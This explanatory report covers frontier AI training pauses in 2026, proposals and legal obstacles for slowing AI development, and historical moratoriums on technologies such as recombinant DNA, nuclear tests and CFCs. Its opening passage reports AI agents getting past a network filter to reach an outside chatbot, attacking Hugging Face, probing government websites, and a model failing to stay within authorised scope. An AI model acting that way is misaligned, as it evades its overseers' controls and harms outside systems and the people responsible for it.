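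OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any inference in which those models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

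Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

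| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during security tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got past a network filter, or earlier probing of government sites | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No end date announced |
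| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures to stay within authorised scope | The October release | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | None | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident of 20 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days after that. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The companies that paused also kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

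A training pause can harm a company less than it seems. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. But OpenAI was also short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company closed its $200-a-month plan to new customers that month to save capacity for existing ones. Chips not used for training can serve those customers. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day Amodei announced its training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. That is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the newly listed stock the same day.

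These cases show that a leading company will stop training for some weeks, usually after its own systems have done something alarming, but they give little reason to expect a voluntary halt of several years. The longest delay with a stated minimum is six weeks, and each company decides when to resume. No company returned its products towards GPT-4 level.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

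Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its place at the frontier, where it can do useful safety research. The same incentive makes both countries advance in Li Gan's game. It also made the old pledge least reliable in a close race, when the pledge would have mattered most. The November delay shows that Anthropic may still hold back by choice. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a six-month delay would use up any lead a company is likely to have.

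### The staff letter and Amodei's essays

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter quoted by the AI Futures Project. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development when they decide to, but did not ask for an immediate halt.

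Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, arguing that companies should already be slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents might do. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models reliably act as their developers intend.

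Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He described checkpoints where, once a model reached a set capability, development could continue only if there was evidence of particular safety properties.

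The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes principles for American legislation. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He would also let the government block a release, or internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. His most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

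The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the creation of the next. It interrupts this loop only partly, because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is usually almost as good. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
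|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly stronger models. Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so any error in it affects both analyses. Still, neither result is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

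Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees about safety, and thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. The disagreement may be partly about who would join a pause. On his blog, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, but not the other two.

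### Who can check a company's delay

A company that announces a pause usually controls all the evidence for it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish records of how staff use a new model during it. The company also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt, and what counts as research that makes models more capable.

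The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing offers some indirect evidence of the delay. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would expose Anthropic to legal claims, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. But the prospectus does not establish how long the delay lasted or whether staff used the time for safety.

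Embedded evaluators could answer these questions. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the evaluators Amodei has in mind as outsiders with continuing access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Someone with that access could check the company's chip schedule to see whether a large run had started. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators.

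In a first trial, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders can therefore learn a great deal about a company's pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. According to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their methods. An evaluator who works at a company by invitation can report that the company has resumed training early but cannot stop it.

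A waiting period would be easier to check if developers had to register their models. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The auditor could later confirm which version the developer had registered, and when, without holding the model. Until a set number of days had passed, staff could use that version only for safety testing, although they could continue training it. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a particular purpose, such as countering a harmful model already in circulation.

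This would prevent a company from backdating the start of a wait. The auditor would also need records of which models ran on the company's chips, to detect the use of a version the company had never registered.

### The antitrust obstacle

Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that consensus could be hard to reach. Even willing companies would have a legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement to hold back better products much like an agreement to limit output. The companies' safety motive might not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was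 lawful because it protected public safety.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain, examined the problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. All of them resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

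| Version | Why developers would pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Any developer can carry on |
| Agreement | A contract between the developers | The greatest antitrust risk |
| Shared auditor | A commitment to pause if the auditor finds danger in any member's model | Still depends on an agreement between rivals |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them | A legislature has to act first |

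The pauses of 2026 resemble the voluntary version, except that other developers did not pause too. A company may lawfully pause on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law that requires them all to pause. The legal difficulty arises when a company promises to pause on condition that its rivals do. That promise is also the most likely to last, because it removes the fear of being overtaken. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he suggests limited exemptions from antitrust law.

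Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the United States a model for an antitrust exemption. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. That was meant to increase supply, and nobody has tested whether the section could cover an agreement to hold back a technology.

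In 2023, a freeze would have needed an exemption for only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American. A freeze at today's frontier would also have to include Chinese developers, and an American exemption gives no control over them.

### What existing law can stop

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits the capability of the models companies may train. The compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law only trigger duties. However, governments have some powers to interfere with particular models.

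The strongest American example is the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. A similar order covering an unfinished model could disrupt its training by barring frontier companies' many foreign researchers from working on it. But a company with enough American staff could continue, so such an order is an unreliable way to impose a cap for years. President Biden's 2023 reporting order, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote that act to secure supplies and information for national defence, and it does not expressly authorise a cap on private research. The Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive claims, which might include a false claim to have paused, but this power does not require companies to pause.

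OpenAI is also bound by commitments about how it makes safety decisions, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when it changed its corporate structure in 2025. Not For Private Gain argues that these commitments cover choices such as how soon to resume training after the Hugging Face attack, and that the non-profit that controls OpenAI is accountable for those choices. The commitments govern who decides and what they must consider, but they do not limit how capable its models can be or bind other companies.

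The European Commission has broader formal powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and require their providers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A return to GPT-4 level would need this kind of power over existing products. But the Commission can use it only where a provider breaks its duties or a model poses a serious risk, and would have to justify each case with more than a score above GPT-4's. The act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot stop an American company from training a stronger model in Texas and using it internally.

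On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditors could report on a pause, but the accord gives nobody the power to order one.

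### Bills and designs for a binding limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. This is separate from Sanders's bill to pause training above 10²⁵ operations. A construction ban is easy to check because a data centre is hard to hide while it is being built. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but not limit what developers do with existing chips, which could already complete hundreds of training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's every year.

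The AI Futures Project suggests rules that act on the existing chips instead. It believes that the US government could make companies slow down now with very little preparation, and describes four options:

- Companies would have to use all their chips to serve outside customers. This would stop frontier training but leave existing products on sale.
- At least 70 per cent of computing power would go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, with the code and results published. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable.
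- Companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The first option comes closest to a freeze at today's frontier. It also suits companies better than a general shutdown, because they could keep earning money from their existing models. Auditors with extensive access would check that customers were genuine. Otherwise a developer could pay another firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. Even with these audits, the developer could stockpile data for later, and its staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

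The second option relies on publication because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that improves capability. A company that must share its discoveries with every competitor has less reason to use those chips to get ahead. The fourth option would restrict only dangerous work, but estimates of the danger would be subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power would apply equally to every company. Lifland now favours limits on computing power over Amodei's plan to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

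Anthropic's public statements about a federal AI law have differed from its lobbying. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory tests. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and according to Tech Trenches, it would have given the government much narrower powers. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt a model and showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company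 would revise that part, and in his November essay Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

The leaked draft would not have let the government maintain a cap, because a cap has to apply before anyone can show that a particular disaster is imminent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when he called for the race to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries instead about government power. He wrote that Amodei had no plan for controlling officials with the power to stop AI, and that rules only large companies can afford would protect them from new competitors. A waiting period does hurt an established company less than one trying to catch up. A uniform cap would favour the leaders even more by preserving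 their lead, unless challengers could still train up to the same level.

### Public support

Americans have tended to support a pause in polls, though the size of the majority has varied with the wording of the question. After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against, depending on how it described the proposal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

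In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, about 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute itself campaigns for such limits.

All these surveys predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. Support for a freeze may be broad, but the surveys were about systems that did not yet exist, so they don't measure how many people would give up tools they already use to return to GPT-4 level.

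## What earlier limits on technology show

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, so evidence about limits that hold for years must come from other technologies. Matthew Barnett divides moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that become indefinite bans. The ones that ended quickly include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause in funding for gain-of-function research. His examples of indefinite bans are those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable human gene editing. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

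Two of these examples have moved between the categories. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but that moratorium collapsed within three years, and the treaty that lasted came later. The United States lifted its gain-of-function pause in 2017 and has since imposed a wider ban on funding. How long a limit lasts therefore depends partly on what was intended, but also heavily on who gains by breaking it, whether others would notice, and whether people can get what they want in another way.

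### Moratoriums on research

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and she dropped the experiment. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and used the bacteria to copy frog DNA.

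In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards or could contain them. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg's group asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA.

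The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed it, though nobody inspected laboratories. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, with some dissent, to resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the rules matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory security and a weakened strain of bacteria. In one required strain, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

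Commercial interest in gene cloning began before the moratorium ended. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic cloning technique in November 1974. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter asking for the moratorium. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and joined a race to produce human insulin in bacteria.

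In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, another contender in that race, cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria copy) that NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher had mistaken "approved" for "certified", but the team went on studying the clones after learning of the breach. The breach came to light through rumours, a reporter's call and a university investigation, and the team eventually destroyed the clones. Genentech avoided the strictest rules, which applied to natural DNA, by building an insulin gene from chemicals. A compute threshold leaves a similar gap when a developer can gain the same capability through post-training.

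The rules loosened with experience. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without a documented hazard to public health. He doubts that the Asilomar method would work for later controversies, because in 1975 the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before lasting opposition formed. He expects deadlock where economic interests or moral values divide people. AI already involved large economic interests by the time of the 2023 letter, since Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

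Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, it became controversial when two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium starting in 2012. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some of this work. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials looked for such experiments in the grant applications they already reviewed. They could exempt urgent work and encouraged scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

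Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause on funding for gain-of-function research affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. NIH lifted the pause after three years and two months with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), and reviewed proposals under a new framework instead.

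That framework had eight criteria, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. One required that no safer method could answer the research question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that scientists could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one strain can evolve to spread among ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had studied mutations without live virus during the pause, and he planned to test them in viruses next.

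The restrictions returned under President Trump. A policy dated 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese website 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain halted. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy's wording is so vague that it could prove too loose or too strict.

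In both cases the government could easily enforce its rules because it funded the research. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so withdrawing grants would not stop them.

The limits on human cloning and germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, have lasted longer. Many countries prohibit both. In 2015, after the CRISPR–Cas9 tool had made embryos much easier to edit, scientists called for a voluntary halt to clinical use. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper, notes that some of them had also led the 1974 call and that they used Asilomar as their precedent.

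In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found his entry in a register of clinical trials shortly before. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not raised a public alarm, and any AI agreement that relies on whistleblowers could fail in the same way. A third edited child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

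He Jiankui's breach of the limits on heritable gene editing did not start a race, mainly because others had little to gain from following him. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Similarly, few people want a cloned child. The temptation to edit embryos may be growing, since American start-ups began raising money for research on it in 2025.

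### Limits on weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no binding agreement and no inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

A complete ban on nuclear tests would have needed inspections, because a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on how many. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, by sampling the air for fallout and listening for the blast. Underground tests remained legal, and the three countries carried out more than a thousand of them.

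The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned atmospheric nuclear tests in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and none of the three has openly conducted one since. France and China stayed outside the treaty, and China carried out the last acknowledged atmospheric test in 1980. Even so, one suspected breach remains unresolved. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion over the ocean south of Africa, but no state has admitted to a test.

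The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, was more ambitious and harder to check. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report 188 parties and no documented biological attack by one state on another in 50 years. They credit the convention with keeping people safe from biological warfare, although it has no provisions for verification.

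The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it from the start. Its secret weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

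The absence of attacks is weak evidence that the Biological Weapons Convention worked. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and the states best able to build them also had nuclear weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. For an AI agreement, the Soviet programme is the most worrying case in this history, because it involved a great power, a large secret workforce and facilities that, like data centres, had a plausible civilian purpose.

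### Did the treaty stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

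*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, treats this record as the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. The article mostly credits the United States for the restraint of other countries. American allies did not build nuclear weapons because they expected American protection, while Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain.

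The United States used its leverage as their military protector to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s. But inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991.

But the count of four is weak evidence of how well the treaty binds its members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and most historians date Israel's first weapons to about 1967, before the treaty existed. Only North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew and then tested a bomb. Security guarantees also don't explain some cases of restraint. Sweden abandoned its programme without a formal American guarantee. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 1991 and joined the treaty later in the decade.

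Most American allies were covered by both a US security guarantee and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the effects of the two can't be separated. It is reasonable to think that protection reduced the demand for nuclear weapons, while inspections reassured states about their neighbours and made a secret programme slower and riskier.

Plan A would offer smaller states a similar exchange. The United States and China would gain less from it, since neither could rely on the other for protection. The nuclear treaty also required little of the states that were ahead. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. A pause on frontier AI would instead restrict the leading states first.

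### A product already on sale

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty has since ended nearly 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances it controls.

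The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for returning AI to GPT-4 level, because it required people to give up something they already used. Chemical companies could supply replacements at a tolerable cost, and essential uses such as asthma inhalers received temporary exemptions. Richer countries paid developing ones to switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, much as the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would deny chips to countries that don't join.

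Atmospheric measurements exposed a serious breach of the Montreal Protocol without any factory inspections. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although official production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. After the Chinese authorities intervened, emissions fell back by 2019.

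### The cases compared

| Limit | What it restricts | Gain from a breach | How a breach comes to light | Substitute | Record, and what ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Discoveries, then patents and drugs | Publications, colleagues, rumours | Other experiments, later synthetic genes | Seven months; ended when scientists agreed on safety rules |
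| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US grants for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Discoveries and grants | Grant applications and reports | Studies without live virus | Three years; ended with a review framework, followed by a wider ban in 2026 |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Explosions in air, space and water | Better weapons | Fallout, sound, satellites | Underground tests | No acknowledged breach by the original parties; sustained by easy detection and the substitute |
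| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1970 | New nuclear-armed states | Security and status | Inspections, intelligence, test explosions | An ally's protection | Nine nuclear states; sustained by inspections, guarantees and control of materials |
| Biological weapons, 1975 | Development, production, stockpiling | A secret weapon | Accidents and defectors | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Still in force; the Soviet Union broke it for about 17 years |
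| Human cloning and germline editing | Births of cloned or edited children | Fame and a small market | Medical records, colleagues, announcements | Embryo screening | Decades, with one known set of breaches; sustained by law and low demand |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Production and use | Lower costs | Measurements of the atmosphere | Other chemicals | Still in force; sustained by substitutes, aid and trade rules |

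The strictness of inspection explains less of this record than one might expect. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the rules on germline editing came with international inspectors, yet the Soviet Union broke the convention on an industrial scale, while only one scientist is known to have broken the germline rules. The Soviet government believed it could gain a military advantage, whereas a fertility clinic had little to gain from editing embryos.

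The limits on atmospheric nuclear tests and CFCs held well, even though the temptation to break them was stronger. Outsiders could detect violations of either limit by sampling the air, and those who complied could pursue most of their original purpose by other means.

### The cases missing from the table

Seven well-known cases are a poor sample, because a limit becomes well known when it succeeds or fails dramatically. Many others failed quietly, and leaving most of them out makes limits look more durable than they are. In 1899, for example, states at the Hague Peace Conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. France and Germany did not sign its renewal in 1907, and bombing from the air was routine a decade later.

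Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, that the record also makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that states built and forget those they considered and dropped. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. If a state gives up a technology early, later observers may assume that it could never have worked.

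Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, but says many need much more analysis. Some may not involve restraint. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol also stored far more energy than the batteries of the time. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive. If researchers count every abandoned technology as a successful limit, they will overestimate how often people give up something useful.

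The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Someone must have expected to gain substantial value from the technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes products nobody wanted, but it requires researchers to know what people expected to gain and why they refrained.

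AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* includes three cases of technologies being held back. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. Safety regulation raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold. Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

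All three cases suggest that social norms and regulation can hold back something very valuable. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely credits them for benefits. But much of the value would have gone to the public rather than to one company. A vaccine maker, for instance, might have earned little extra by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models, so a frontier pause would be a harder test of norms and regulation than any of the three.

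### What a limit on AI shares with the lasting ones

Like nuclear non-proliferation, a cap at GPT-4 level would rely on a physical bottleneck. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a large model takes advanced chips. The bottleneck in AI is less secure, because chips have millions of legitimate users and the number needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. By contrast, a bomb still takes kilograms of nuclear material, and CFCs are as easy to identify as they were when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987.

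A breach would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test, because no instrument abroad can detect a new model the way air samples detect fallout. In this respect, an AI cap is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the nuclear test ban. Inspections inside data centres could partly make up for this, but the nuclear powers failed to agree on a complete test ban because it required on-site inspections.

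Maas finds that states and companies gave up technologies more readily when development would take a long time, the payoff was uncertain and no intermediate step was profitable. They also did so more readily when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI differs on most of these points, since each improved model can earn money and several companies are competing to build the next one. The main exception is public unease, which accidents such as Chernobyl strengthened for decades in the case of nuclear power.

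The closest historical parallel to a 2023 freeze on frontier AI development is the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. In both cases, few groups could do the work, and many of the people asking for a halt were researchers in the field. But the moratorium covered two kinds of experiment for seven months and left the rest of biology free to continue. An AI freeze lasting years would have halted development of the main product of companies that had just begun to sell it.

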